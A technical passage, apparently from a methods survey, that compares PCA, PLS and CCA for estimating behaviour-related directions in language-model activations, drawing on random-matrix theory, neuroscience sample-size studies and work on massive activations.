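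More data fixes the problem only if it lowers d/n. According to *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices*, ordinary PCA is inconsistent when d/n tends to a positive constant, meaning that its direction never converges to the true one. *Surprising Asymptotic Conical Structure in Critical Sample Eigen-Directions* (2013) also covers spikes that grow. The result then depends on the ratio of d to the product of n and the spike size. If this ratio tends to zero, the sample direction converges to the true one. If it tends to a positive constant, the sample direction ends up on a cone around the true one, at a fixed angle to it. If it grows without limit, the sample direction becomes useless.

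### The value of unlabelled activations

Comparing the methods at equal n is unfair to PCA in one respect, because PCA can also use unlabelled activations. Getting more activations only requires running the model on more text, while each label requires someone or something to judge a response. A researcher with 200 labels could easily have 200,000 unlabelled activations.

With 200,000 activations, d/n is 0.02, the threshold falls to 0.14, and PCA's cosine with the true direction is 0.997. The difference in means would need about 160,000 labelled examples to reach the same cosine. With about 500 unlabelled activations, PCA's cosine is 0.40, the same as the difference in means gets from 200 labelled examples. *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) states the general result that, as d/n tends to zero, every spike exceeds the threshold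 and the transition disappears.

This advantage depends on how often the behaviour occurs in the unlabelled text. The variance that a behaviour adds is p(1 − p) times the squared distance between the class means, where p is the share of examples that show it. If 1% of the 200,000 activations came from refusals, θ would fall from 4 to 0.16, barely above the threshold, and PCA's cosine would drop from 0.997 to 0.40. The 200 labelled examples, half of them refusals, would then do as well as the 200,000 unlabelled ones. Unlabelled data help most when the researcher can choose prompts that often produce the behaviour.

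Nuisance variation is the more serious problem. If topic gives another direction a variance of 10, that direction becomes the first principal component, because the behaviour's direction has a variance of only 5. Collecting more activations only makes the estimate of the topic direction more precise. The behaviour's direction is still among the components, but PCA doesn't identify which one it is.

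A researcher can use PCA on unlabelled activations to reduce the number of dimensions, then use labels to estimate the behaviour's direction within the components that remain. Suppose 49 nuisance directions each have variance 10, and the top 50 components of the 200,000 unlabelled activations contain almost all of the behaviour's direction. With 200 labels, the difference in means has a cosine of 0.39 with the true direction if computed in the full space and 0.78 if computed within those 50 components. CCA within the same components reaches about 0.98, because it also suppresses the nuisance directions and has four labelled examples per dimension.

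### Why plain CCA fits any labels

When d exceeds n, CCA can find a perfect sample correlation even if the activations are unrelated to the behaviour. For example, centring 200 activations in general position gives a data matrix of rank 199, whose columns span the whole space of centred score vectors of length 200. For any centred scores, some weight vector therefore gives projections that match them exactly. The sample correlation is 1 whether the labels are real, shuffled or generated by coin tosses. Infinitely many weight vectors achieve this, because adding any direction in which the sample activations do not vary leaves the projections unchanged.

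Software often resolves the tie with a pseudoinverse, which picks the shortest of these vectors. In the invented case, the cosines with the true direction are then as follows, with ordinary CCA taking over once n exceeds d:

| Examples | Difference in means (PLS) | PCA | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 2,000 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 4,000 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
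| 5,000 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| 20,000 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 200,000 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.987 |

In the CCA column, the cosine rises, falls and rises again as n grows. With 200 examples, the sample activations are almost at right angles to one another, so the smallest-norm exact fit is nearly the difference in means. The cosine peaks at about 0.62 near 1,270 examples, then drops sharply as n approaches d, where an exact fit is still just possible but requires very large weights. Doubling a dataset from 2,000 to 4,000 prompts would therefore give a much worse direction. Above n = d, CCA's squared cosine is that of the difference in means multiplied by 1 − d/n, so CCA still finds a poor direction when n is only slightly larger than d, the minimum for ordinary CCA.

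The cause is the inverse of Σ. With 5,000 examples, the sample variances along the principal components of pure noise range from about 0.009 to 3.6, although every true variance is 1. CCA divides by these sample variances, so it magnifies some directions 400 times more than others purely by chance.

Ridge CCA reduces the error from whitening by adding a constant to every variance. With a constant of 1, the variances range from 1.009 to 4.6, so the most favoured direction gets less than five times the weight of the least favoured. In this example, larger constants work better, up to the limit where ridge CCA becomes PLS, because the noise is equal in every direction and whitening has nothing to correct. Real activations have very uneven variance, so whitening them can help more than it hurts.

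The other remedy is to run PCA first and apply CCA to the top k components, with k well below n. Like PCA alone, this loses any variation related to the behaviour that lies outside the k components. But the components can be estimated from unlabelled activations, as in the example with 49 nuisance directions, so finding them doesn't depend on the few labelled examples.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) examines measures of how similar two layers are, given their activations on the same inputs. It proves that a measure is useless if it ignores invertible linear transformations of a layer and the layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. Any two such layers with full-rank activations are linear transformations of each other on those inputs, so the measure gives both the same similarity to any third layer. CCA ignores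 these transformations, which had made it seem a natural choice because the next layer's weights could undo them anyway.

Kornblith and colleagues also argued that the scale of a direction is informative, because networks trained from different random starting points had similar large principal components. CCA discards information about scale. Their alternative, centred kernel alignment (CKA), sums the squared entries of the cross-covariance matrix between the two layers and divides by a measure of each layer's size. Like PLS, it doesn't require inverting a matrix. CKA matched corresponding layers across these networks, which CCA-based measures failed to do.

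An earlier fix, singular vector CCA, runs PCA on each layer and keeps enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) points out that this truncation loses CCA's invariance to linear transformations, because such a transformation can change which components are kept. It describes CKA as popular for comparing representations because it needs no such step. The parallel with behaviour scores is imperfect because a similarity measure has to summarise two whole layers, whereas a researcher studying refusal wants one direction, which may explain little of the variance. A large principal component that two networks share may be entirely irrelevant to refusal.

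### Theorems for many scores

The theory of PLS with several scores has advanced quickly since 2025, but it assumes that the number of scores q grows in proportion to n and d. Léger and Chatelain say that their analysis does not cover a single score. Most studies of behaviour have only one, so their theorems do not settle the usual choice between PCA and PLS. For a yes/no label, the formula for the difference in means settles that choice. The formula has no threshold, and its cosine rises gradually from the first few examples.

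Léger and Chatelain model each table as a sum of joint components, which appear in both tables, individual components, which appear in only one, and noise. They compare PLS-SVD on the cross-covariance matrix with PCA on each table separately. If PCA detects every joint component in both tables, PLS-SVD also detects them all, with a wider gap from the noise. PLS-SVD sometimes succeeds where PCA fails. The proof assumes that there are no individual components and that each joint component follows exactly the same pattern across examples in both tables.

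Their formulas show how much extra scores could help in the invented case. Suppose the researcher has no clean label for the 200 responses but has 50 ratings of each. Each rating is 0.3 for responses with the behaviour and −0.3 for the rest, plus independent noise of variance one. PLS on one of these ratings gives a direction with a cosine of about 0.13, and PLS-SVD on all 50 gives 0.37, close to the 0.40 from perfect labels. PCA on the activations still finds nothing. Running PLS on the average of the 50 ratings also gives 0.37, so PLS-SVD has an advantage only if the ratings differ in quality or sign and the researcher does not know how to weight them.

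Raters may not score every response. *Missing-Data-Induced Phase Transitions in Spectral Partial Least Squares* (Gjølbye, Kargaard and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect of filling randomly missing entries with zeros. Missing scores weaken the signal, and the strength needed for detection grows as one over the square root of the fraction present, so having only half the ratings raises it by a factor of 1.4. Missing entries in the predictors also tilt the estimated direction, and a stronger signal cannot correct the tilt. Activations are normally complete, so a study with missing ratings would normally face only the weaker signal. The analysis assumes noise-free, already whitened predictors with no more dimensions than examples, and these assumptions do not fit most work on activations well.

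The theorem that favours PLS-SVD depends heavily on the assumption that the patterns in both tables are identical. In *Spectral Thresholds in Correlated Spiked Models*, Mergny and Zdeborová let the pattern in the scores correlate only partly with the pattern in the activations. They found that when the correlation is low, there is a broad range of signal strengths at which PCA succeeds on each table separately and PLS fails.

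When n, d and q are all equal and the signal is equally strong in both tables, the equations imply that PCA needs a spike larger than 1. PLS needs a spike larger than 0.73 if the two patterns are identical, 1.07 if their correlation is 0.5 and 1.49 if it is 0.2. The two thresholds are equal at a correlation of about 0.58. The correlation could easily be lower than that if the ratings reflect several things besides the behaviour.

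PLS does best when one table has a strong signal and the other a weak one, because the strong signal can make the weak one detectable even when it is below the detection threshold for its own table. For example, the behaviour is clear in the 50 ratings but not in the activations. The optimal estimator in this model combines the cross-covariance matrix with the covariance matrices within each table, and it detects signals that PLS misses. Mergny and Zdeborová also prove that, with one component and more examples than the two tables have columns in total, PLS detects a signal wherever CCA does. Their noise has equal variance in every direction, so this result, like the CCA column in the table above, does not cover the case that whitening is meant for.

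Detecting a signal is also easier than interpreting the output. Léger and Chatelain describe three defects of PLS-SVD directions:

- **Spurious components.** A strong nuisance direction in the activations can produce its own PLS component even if it has nothing to do with the scores, because noise in the scores correlates with it by chance. With 200 examples, 4,096 dimensions and 50 scores, this happens once the nuisance direction's variance exceeds that of the noise by about 43. The matching direction in score space is then random, so it should change completely in a new sample.
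- **Duplicated components.** If the two patterns correlate only partly, one joint component can produce two pairs of PLS directions. In one of their simulations, two joint components gave three.
- **Skewed directions.** With more than one joint component, noise makes each PLS direction converge to a distorted mixture of the true ones. The distortion persists as n and d grow together and fades only as the signal becomes very strong.

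PLS can rank duplicates of one component above another real component. In a simulation by Mergny and Zdeborová with two true components, the top two PLS pairs both came from the same one. The other appeared only at ranks three and four, so a researcher who kept just the top two pairs would have missed it.

A PLS component can also be large by chance, so its size is not reliable evidence of a relationship. *Optimal Cleaning for Singular Values of Cross-Covariance Matrices* (Benaych-Georges, Bouchaud and Potters, 2020) simulates two unrelated tables, each with 25,000 examples and 2,500 columns. The true covariances are all zero, but the singular values of the sample cross-covariance matrix spread well above zero. For columns of variance one, theory puts the largest at about 0.66, even with ten examples per column. The paper proposes a way to shrink the singular values towards more accurate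 estimates. This improves the estimated strength of a relationship but not its direction, because the singular vectors stay the same.

### Does PLS converge as dimensions grow?

PLS faces a limit similar to those on PCA, even though it uses labels. Chun and Keleş (2010) proved this in *Sparse partial least squares regression for simultaneous dimension reduction and variable selection* for PLS regression with a fixed number of components and a single score. Under their model, the estimated coefficients converge to the true ones if d/n tends to zero and fail to converge if d/n tends to a positive constant. They proved a matching result for a fixed number of scores that all depend on the same combination of predictors.

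The invented case shows why. If d and n both grow tenfold, to 40,960 dimensions and 20,000 examples, and the class means stay 4 apart, then 4d/n does not change and the cosine stays at 0.81, because each new dimension adds noise but no signal. Chun and Keleş give a similar example in which many irrelevant variables outweigh a fixed number of relevant ones. Their solution is sparse PLS, which sets small weights to zero. This would help with activations if the behaviour showed up in a small subset of the model's dimensions, but if it is spread thinly over all of them, setting weights to zero removes signal as well as noise.

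The result reverses if new dimensions do bring signal. *Estimating sufficient reductions of the predictors in abundant high-dimensional regressions* (2012) responds to Chun and Keleş by studying regressions in which most predictors carry some information about the response, and finds that dimension reduction can then predict well without sparsity. In the invented case, a distance of 4 spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions is a shift of 1/16 in each. If a wider model had the same shift in every dimension, the squared distance between the means would grow in proportion to d, as the noise does. The formula for the difference in means then becomes

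cos² = n/(n + 1,024),

which does not depend on d at all. With 200 examples the cosine is 0.40 at any width, and it tends to 1 as n grows, even if d grows much faster.

The two sides therefore have compatible mathematics but disagree about which kind of data to expect. For a given language model, d is fixed, so the limit is only an approximation. The important quantity is the distance between the class means relative to the noise, which a researcher can estimate for each behaviour. The theorems become relevant when a researcher reuses a small model's sample size for a larger model. If the larger model's extra dimensions separate the behaviour as well as the old ones do, the same number of labels will suffice.

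Cook and Forzani later proved that the prediction error of PLS can tend to zero in high dimensions. Castelli, Gannaz and Marteau (2023) write in *A non-asymptotic analysis of the single component PLS regression* that these results need strong constraints on the coefficients and the predictors. For PLS with one component, the central assumption implies that σ lies exactly along a principal component of the predictors. The invented case satisfies this assumption, so it is an easy test for PLS. In practice, topic or length may correlate with the behaviour and move σ away from any single component.

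Castelli and colleagues drop this assumption and bound the prediction error at any n and d. The bound has two parts. One is the error that would remain if σ were known exactly, because even the true PLS direction may predict the score imperfectly. The other comes from noise in the scores and is proportional to the larger of

Tr(Σ)/(nλ) and ρ(Σ)Tr(Σ)/(nλ²),

where Tr(Σ) is the total variance of the activations, ρ(Σ) is the variance of the first principal component and λ is the variance along the true PLS direction.

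In the invented case, the total variance is 4,100 and both ρ(Σ) and λ are 5, so both expressions equal 820/n. By this measure the problem has 820 effective dimensions rather than 4,096. Suppose one direction unrelated to the behaviour has a variance of 100. The total variance hardly changes, but the larger expression rises to about 16,800/n, about twenty times its previous value. This is an upper bound, so the actual error may be smaller, but it suggests that a single dominant direction can hurt PLS far more than thousands of ordinary noisy dimensions do.

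## Simulations and brain-behaviour data on sample size

Most of the evidence that PLS and CCA need fewer samples than PCA comes from simulations and from neuroscience studies that relate recordings from many brain regions to behaviour. The theorem that favours PLS-SVD over PCA assumes that neither table has strong variation of its own, but simulations can include such variation and brain data contain plenty of it.

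### One shared signal and one private signal

Abdelaleem, Roman and colleagues (2023), in *Simultaneous Dimensionality Reduction*, generated pairs of tables with 1,000 columns each and 100, 300, 1,000 or 3,000 rows. Each table is a sum of three parts:

X = R_X + U_X V_X + P Q_X
Y = R_Y + U_Y V_Y + P Q_Y

U holds the values of private signals, which appear in only one of the tables, and P holds the values of the shared signal, which appears in both. V and Q are the patterns that spread these signals over the columns, and R is independent noise. If X were a table of activations, the private signals would be nuisance variation such as topic, and P would be the behaviour. The authors added the parts together and then divided each column by its standard deviation.

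They varied a signal's strength, γ, from 0.05 to 1, where γ is the variance the signal adds to a typical column relative to the noise. A signal's variance accumulates over the 1,000 columns, so even a signal with γ = 0.05 has 50 times the variance of the noise along its own direction. PCA's detection threshold, √(d/n), is only 1.8 at 300 rows, so PCA can easily detect every signal in the simulation. The difficulty is choosing the right signal among several strong ones, whereas in the invented case with 4,096 dimensions it is finding a faint signal in noise.

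To score a method, the authors fitted it to one pair of tables, projected a fresh pair onto the resulting directions, and correlated the two sets of projections. They then subtracted the correlation that random projections of the same size would give. A score of 0 means the method missed the shared signal, and 1 means it recovered the signal perfectly.

In the simplest case, each table has one private signal and each method returns one direction per table. PCA returns the stronger signal, so it misses a shared signal weaker than the private one, even with 3,000 rows instead of 300. PLS and ridge CCA recover the shared signal almost perfectly at both sizes. Plain CCA fails at 300 rows, where the covariance matrices have no inverse, but recovers the signal almost perfectly at 3,000.

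Keeping two directions per table instead of one lets PCA find the shared signal at every signal strength and sample size. So PCA had already estimated the right direction but ranked it second.

### Thirty private signals

The differences grow when each table has 30 private signals. With one direction kept, PCA does poorly even if the private signals are only about as strong as the shared one, and adding rows helps little. PLS also gets worse, and it improves only when there are many more rows than columns. Ridge CCA stays nearly perfect at every combination of strengths, with either 300 or 3,000 rows.

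A rough calculation shows why PLS does poorly. The private signals in X are unrelated to those in Y, but with 300 rows they correlate slightly by chance, and PLS searches all weighted sums of the 30 signals on each side for the largest covariance. If the private signals are equally strong, the largest chance covariance is about 0.6 times the variance of one private signal. PLS therefore ranks this chance match above any shared signal less than about 0.6 times as strong as a private one. The figure falls to about 0.2 with 3,000 rows, and to about 0.06 with 300 rows and a single private signal on each side.

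CCA compares correlations. At 300 rows, the best chance match among the private signals has a correlation of about 0.6. The shared signal is identical in both tables and far above the noise, so its correlation is close to 1 however weak it is relative to the private signals. Ridge CCA keeps most of this advantage. Abdelaleem and colleagues set its penalty to 0.1 throughout, on a scale where 0 is CCA and 1 is PLS.

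PCA can again compensate by keeping more directions. With 30 directions, it finds some weak shared signals. With 31, enough for all the private signals plus the shared one, it finds the shared signal at every strength. Its score still levels off well below 1 because each extra direction adds noise. At 300 rows, two sets of about 30 random directions have a total correlation nearly twice that of the real shared signal, which is why this baseline is subtracted.

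### The counting argument

Abdelaleem and colleagues explain the ranking by counting unknowns. Suppose two tables share m signals, and each table has k private signals and N columns. The cross-covariance matrix depends only on the shared patterns, which contain m × N numbers for each table. A table with T rows contains T × N numbers, so PLS and CCA need at least m rows. PCA uses the covariance within one table, which also depends on the private patterns, so it needs at least m + k rows. With one shared signal and 30 private signals per table, PLS and CCA need at least 1 row, and PCA needs at least 31.

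These are lower limits that ignore noise. With noise, no method could find a direction in 1,000 dimensions from a single row. The argument does not explain why ridge CCA beats PLS, since both use the cross-covariance, but it does show how PCA needs more data as the number of nuisance signals grows.

The next simulation, with ten shared signals and 1,000 rows, is consistent with the count. Ridge CCA did best when it kept about ten directions. PCA did best with about as many directions as there were shared and private signals combined, and it never beat ridge CCA. Both methods did worse with more directions than their best number, because there were fewer rows per direction. The authors suggest using the gap between these two best numbers to estimate how many private signals a dataset contains.

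They think their results explain earlier findings in neuroscience. Sani and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling behaviorally relevant neural dynamics enabled by preferential subspace identification*, found that reducing the dimensionality of neural activity and behaviour together recovered what the two share with fewer dimensions and samples than reducing each separately.

### Matching pictures of digits

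Another experiment used pairs of real images of handwritten digits. Both images in a pair showed the same digit but came from different originals. One was rotated by up to 90 degrees and rescaled, and the other had a cloudy background. Each image has 784 pixels, and the two share only the identity of the digit.

With 1,000 training pairs, ridge CCA and PLS found the shared information using few directions, PCA needed more, and plain CCA failed. With 10,000 pairs, ridge CCA remained the best, and PCA again needed more directions to reach its peak. With all of the roughly 56,000 pairs, plain CCA came close to ridge CCA.

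The experiment is closer to a study of labelled activations than the simulation is. The pictures in a pair share only a digit, so the true cross-covariance depends only on the average picture of each digit in the two sets. Ten digits give at most nine directions with non-zero covariance, just as a yes/no label gives one. The nuisance variation in the images is neither linear nor Gaussian, unlike the simulation's.

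### The advice to avoid PCA

Abdelaleem and colleagues conclude that researchers looking for covariation between two tables should always avoid PCA and make ridge CCA their first choice. They caution that their main model is linear with random Gaussian patterns, which real data are unlikely to match exactly, and that PLS and CCA work well with few samples only if the number of directions kept matches the number of shared signals.

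The simulations are too limited to support "always". They gave every method the same rows, so PCA could not use extra unlabelled data, which are easy to collect for activations. The shared signal also had a correlation close to 1 between the two tables. CCA relies on this correlation to distinguish the shared signal from chance matches, and in many real datasets the correlation is much lower.

### How many samples a stable direction needs

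Helmer and colleagues studied these lower correlations by simulating two tables with a single true association, setting its correlation to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Within each table, the variances of the principal components follow a power law, so a few components dominate. The researchers drew many samples of each size and compared the estimated weights with the true ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined CCA in a similar way in *Stability test of canonical correlation analysis for studying brain‐behavior relationships*, varying the correlation and the number of subjects per variable.

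Helmer and colleagues measure sample size in samples per feature, counting the columns of both tables as features. Published brain-behaviour studies typically have about 5 samples per feature. When the true correlation is 0.3, CCA needs about 50 to meet all of their criteria: a 90% chance of detecting the association, and errors of at most 10% in its strength, the weights, the projections and the correlations between projections and columns. A 10% error in the weights means a cosine of 0.9 with the true direction.

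PLS needs more. Their software, gemmr, includes a sample-size calculator, and gemmr's *Quickstart* works through an example with 100 features in one table and 50 in the other:

| True correlation | Samples for CCA | Samples for PLS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83,427 | 236,437 |
| 0.3 | 6,562 | 32,769 |
| 0.5 | 2,012 | 13,074 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the requirement is 44 samples per feature for CCA and 218 for PLS. The PLS figures depend on how unevenly variance is distributed within the tables, which users must specify. The PLS requirement also grows faster than the number of features. In the simulations, which mostly had up to 64 features per table, dividing the sample size by the number of features to the power 1.5 brought the PLS results for different numbers of features closest together. By that rule, doubling the features multiplies the necessary samples by 2.8.

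Helmer and colleagues built separate datasets for CCA and PLS, fixed the true weights for the method being tested, and measured how well it recovered them. When variance is uneven, the true CCA and PLS weights are different vectors even in the same data, because CCA weights are a filter and PLS weights are a pattern. The table therefore does not show that CCA would find a given direction with a fifth of the data PLS needs.

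The simulations also simplify in ways that probably make the estimates too low for some studies. They contain one association, and the authors expect several associations to require larger samples. They also include only true directions with at least half the variance of an average principal component, which excludes behaviours that barely affect the data.

### Inflated correlations

When the sample is small, CCA's correlation on the training data is higher than the true correlation, even with more samples than columns. Cross-validation, which fits the weights on one part of the data and computes the correlation on the rest, gives an estimate that is too low by a similar amount, because poorly estimated weights predict poorly.

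Published brain-behaviour studies have the same problem. Helmer and colleagues collected 100 CCA results from 31 publications, and most of the results came from analyses with fewer than 10 samples per feature. The number of samples per feature alone explained 83% of the variance in the reported correlations, although the studies used many kinds of scans and questionnaires. Most of the results were compatible with true correlations anywhere between 0 and about 0.5.

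gemmr's *Empirical data* lists six published correlations from the Human Connectome Project, a collection of brain scans and behavioural measures from about 1,000 people. All six studies reduced each table to 100 principal components. The last column below gives the largest correlation that CCA would find, on average, between two completely unrelated Gaussian tables of that size. For two tables of 100 columns it is about 2√(c(1 − c)), where c is 100 divided by the number of subjects.

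| Subjects | Published correlation | Expected from unrelated tables |
|---|---|---|
| 461 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 498 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 818 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| 819 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 1,001 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 1,094 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The published correlations are all higher than chance would produce, so there may well be a real association. But overfitting accounts for most of each correlation, and for nearly all of the decline in correlations as sample size increases.

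### Weights that agree with each other and are wrong

Helmer and colleagues applied CCA and PLS to separate small samples from one simulated population. The CCA weights had almost nothing in common across samples. The PLS weights often agreed fairly well, but they were far from the true weights and shared a bias towards the first principal component.

Sampling error pulls the PLS direction toward the largest principal components. With n samples and a score of variance one, the error in the estimated covariance between a component and the score has a variance of about s/n, where s is the component's variance, so the errors are typically largest for the largest components. Suppose there are 100 components with variances of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the scores are pure noise. The PLS direction then has a typical cosine of about 0.4 with the first component, compared with 0.1 for a random direction.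 CCA avoids this pull by whitening the data.

PLS weights also tend towards the first principal component in brain data. *Static and dynamic fMRI-derived functional connectomes represent largely similar information* compares ways of measuring connections between brain regions and relates each to behaviour. The PLS weights on the behavioural measures had a correlation of about 0.80 with the first behavioural principal component, against 0.10 to 0.25 for CCA. PLS also generalised worse than CCA. Its projections correlated at 0.15 to 0.20 in the training data and at 0 to 0.05 in the test data.

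Helmer and colleagues tested their conclusions on data from 948 people in the Human Connectome Project and 20,000 in the UK Biobank. They reduced brain connections and behavioural measures to 100 components each, then repeatedly compared the weights from two non-overlapping groups. In the Connectome data, where the groups had at most 474 people, CCA weights hardly agreed between groups and PLS weights agreed moderately, even though both methods had found a statistically significant association in the full sample. In the UK Biobank, groups of up to 10,000 people, or 50 per feature, gave nearly identical weights, and the training and cross-validated correlations converged at about 0.5.

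Reducing the tables further can lower the number of samples needed. For the Connectome data, an automatic rule chose 68 brain components and 32 behavioural ones, which raised the cross-validated correlation and the stability of the weights. In the UK Biobank, CCA improved with more brain components up to about 20 to 40, while PLS levelled off after about 5 to 10. The paper advises against fixing the number at 100 by habit, because dropping too many components can discard part of the association, and a weaker association needs more samples.

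A large sample can be sufficient for one behaviour and too small for another. *Comparing the stability and reproducibility of brain-behavior relationships* applied CCA and PLS to cortical thickness in more than 9,000 children. The study found a stable association with cognitive test scores, with a CCA correlation of 0.21. The association with a checklist of behavioural problems had a correlation of 0.13 and was statistically significant but not consistently stable. Interpolating between gemmr's CCA figures suggests that CCA needs about 100 samples per feature at a correlation of 0.21 and 300 at 0.13. The study had somewhat more than 100 samples per feature, counting 68 brain regions and a few behaviour scores.

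### CCA and PLS on shrinking subsamples

McIntosh (2021), in *Comparison of Canonical Correlation and Partial Least Squares analyses*, ran both methods on the same data, which makes the comparison more direct. He drew 500 random subsamples from large datasets at each of five sample sizes, from 500 down to 20, and checked whether the results remained stable.

When the columns within each table were only weakly or moderately correlated, the two methods performed similarly. One analysis related six attitudes to age, education and sex in a German COVID-19 survey of 11,669 respondents. Both methods detected the main associations in about 75% of subsamples of 500 respondents and about 25% of subsamples of 100, but hardly more often than chance in subsamples of 20.

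They diverged when columns within a table were highly correlated, as activation dimensions often are. One such dataset, from the same survey, related six questions about resilience to four about mental wellbeing. Another was simulated, with 50 columns in one table, 4 in the other, and two true associations. McIntosh split each subsample in half many times, found the weights in one half and measured the strength of the association in the other. The table gives the average strength divided by its standard deviation, for the first pair of directions. Values below about 2 mean the association did not reliably reappear.

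| Subsample | Survey: PLS | Survey: CCA | Simulation: PLS | Simulation: CCA | Simulation after PCA: PLS | Simulation after PCA: CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13.8 | 15.6 | 9.4 | 5.8 | 8.2 | 9.9 |
| 250 | 9.9 | 9.7 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 | – | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | – | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In the survey data, CCA did as well as PLS with 250 people. With 50 people, or 5 samples per feature, CCA failed but PLS still worked. In the simulation, CCA was already weaker than PLS with 500 samples, and it could not run with 100 because each half of the data had only 50 rows for 50 columns.

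This seems to contradict the finding that PLS needs more samples than CCA. The results differ partly because McIntosh measured whether an association reappears, while Helmer and colleagues measured how close the estimated weights are to the true ones. PLS weights can be repeatable but wrong. PLS's bias towards high-variance components cannot fully explain McIntosh's result, because a direction unrelated to the scores would not covary with them in the held-out half. The survey's resilience questions all measure much the same thing, so the dominant direction in that table was probably the one related to wellbeing. PLS does well when the direction with the most variance is also the one related to behaviour.

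Running PCA first and keeping seven components made the methods almost equal, as the last two columns show. This happened because McIntosh standardised the component scores before applying either method, which whitened them, and PLS on whitened data is CCA. If he had kept the components' original variances, PLS would have given nearly the same result as on the full table, because the seven components held 98% of the variance. The PCA step helped CCA by removing small, poorly estimated components.

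McIntosh warns that this works only if the components are stable. He knew from the design of his simulation that the first six components contained everything relevant, and he used the full dataset to correct the signs of components from the subsamples. A researcher with only 100 samples would have neither that knowledge nor a larger dataset for correcting the signs.

### Why both findings hold

Abdelaleem and colleagues got nearly perfect results from 300 rows and 2,000 columns in total, or 0.15 samples per feature. Helmer and colleagues recommend 50 samples per feature, more than 300 times as many. Abdelaleem and colleagues rank the methods on the same data, whereas Helmer and colleagues examine whether any of them is accurate enough to interpret. PLS can outperform PCA and still return a poor direction. The two groups also assume very different signals.

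The difference is easiest to see for PLS with a single score of variance one. Let v be the variance of the activations along the true PLS direction, and r the correlation of their projections with the score. The true covariance vector has squared length r²v, and the error in its estimate has squared length of about Tr(Σ)/n, where Tr(Σ) is the total variance. The estimate's cosine with the true direction is then given by

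cos² = r²v / (r²v + Tr(Σ)/n).

This generalizes the earlier formula for the difference in means. The three cases below each set the noise, or the average variance per dimension, to one.

| Case | r²v | Samples per dimension | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak association, r = 0.3 and v = 1 | 0.09 | 5 | 0.56 |
| The same | 0.09 | 50 | 0.90 |
| Weakest shared signal in the simulated tables, with no private signals | 50 | 0.3 | 0.97 |
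| Invented case with 4,096 dimensions | 4 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| The same | 4 | 1.1 | 0.90 |

The first case comes close to the recommendation of 50 samples per feature, although it has one score where Helmer and colleagues had a table. The simulated shared signal is more than 500 times stronger by this measure. Samples per feature is therefore useful only for comparing associations of similar strength. Private signals also increase the error, because they add to Tr(Σ).

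Helmer and colleagues studied plain CCA in depth and a sparse version briefly, but not ridge CCA, which did best in the simulations with private signals. Ridge CCA would probably need fewer samples than their figures for CCA, but none of these studies measured how many it needs at a correlation of 0.3.

### From brain scans to activations

Studies of activations usually have a single behaviour score instead of a second large table, so researchers do not have to match the number of directions to the number of shared signals. However, they also lose an advantage that PLS and CCA had in the simulations. Combining 1,000 columns of Y that share a signal removes almost all of the noise from it, while a single rating by one person keeps all of its noise. This matters little for an accurate label of whether the model refused, but it could matter a lot for a rough rating of politeness.

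The correlations between activations and behaviour may also be much higher than those in brain research, where Helmer and colleagues cite an average cross-validated correlation of 0.17. Linear classifiers often separate activations with and without a property almost perfectly, as Galeone and colleagues found for questions about fake and real entities. Such properties need far fewer than 50 samples per dimension, though a graded score that the activations predict only loosely may need that many.

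Preprocessing also limits the comparison. Abdelaleem and colleagues and McIntosh gave every column a variance of one, while researchers often analyse activations in their original units. This difference in scaling changes the results of PLS and PCA. But standardising the columns does not make the variance equal in every direction, and PLS still had trouble with standardised columns in the simulation with 30 private signals.

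Running a language model on 20,000 prompts is routine, whereas few laboratories can scan 20,000 people. At 50 samples per feature, 4,096 activation dimensions and one score would require about 205,000 labelled examples. That is feasible when a program can compute the score, such as when the behaviour is a number in the model's output, but very expensive when people have to rate each response. Reducing the activations to 50 components first would lower the requirement to 2,550, provided those components still contain the information about the behaviour.

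Prompts count as separate samples only if they differ substantially. A thousand prompts made from ten templates may contain little more information about topic and style than ten prompts do, whereas a thousand people in a brain study are mostly unrelated. But a researcher can write new prompts and repeat the whole analysis on fresh data, which is too expensive for most brain studies. The researcher can then compare the two resulting directions with each other and with the first principal component.

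## How the uneven variance of activations affects each method

Most of the calculations so far assumed that the noise had equal variance in every direction, but in the middle layers of many language models, a single direction holds more than 90% of the activations' variance. How much this harms the results depends on the method, which tokens the activations come from, and how the activations are scaled.

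### Massive activations

According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), Timkey and van Schijndel first reported in 2021 that a few dimensions of GPT-2 take extremely large values. Researchers now call such values massive activations.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes how extremely large activations typically appear in Llama and Qwen models. They are often several orders of magnitude larger than normal, but occur in only a few dimensions, a few tokens and the middle layers. The affected dimensions become large together, in nearly fixed ratios. One or two early feed-forward blocks (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) add these values to the residual stream, where they stay until late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, they appear in the second of 32 layers and disappear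 in the 31st.

The affected token is usually the first one, regardless of its meaning. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B sequences of five random tokens. In their main example, only the first token, a Czech word, developed massive values, which can reach about 400 in this model.

One token with a massive activation is enough to dominate a dataset. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) consider the uncentred activations of all tokens in a text. Let M be the squared length of the first token's activation and R the sum of the squared lengths of the others. They prove that a single direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length. If the first activation is 100 times as long as each of 127 others, that share is at least 98.7%. To test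 whether the massive activation causes this concentration, they deleted what the first feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B adds to the first token. The massive values did not appear, and the activations stayed spread over more directions.

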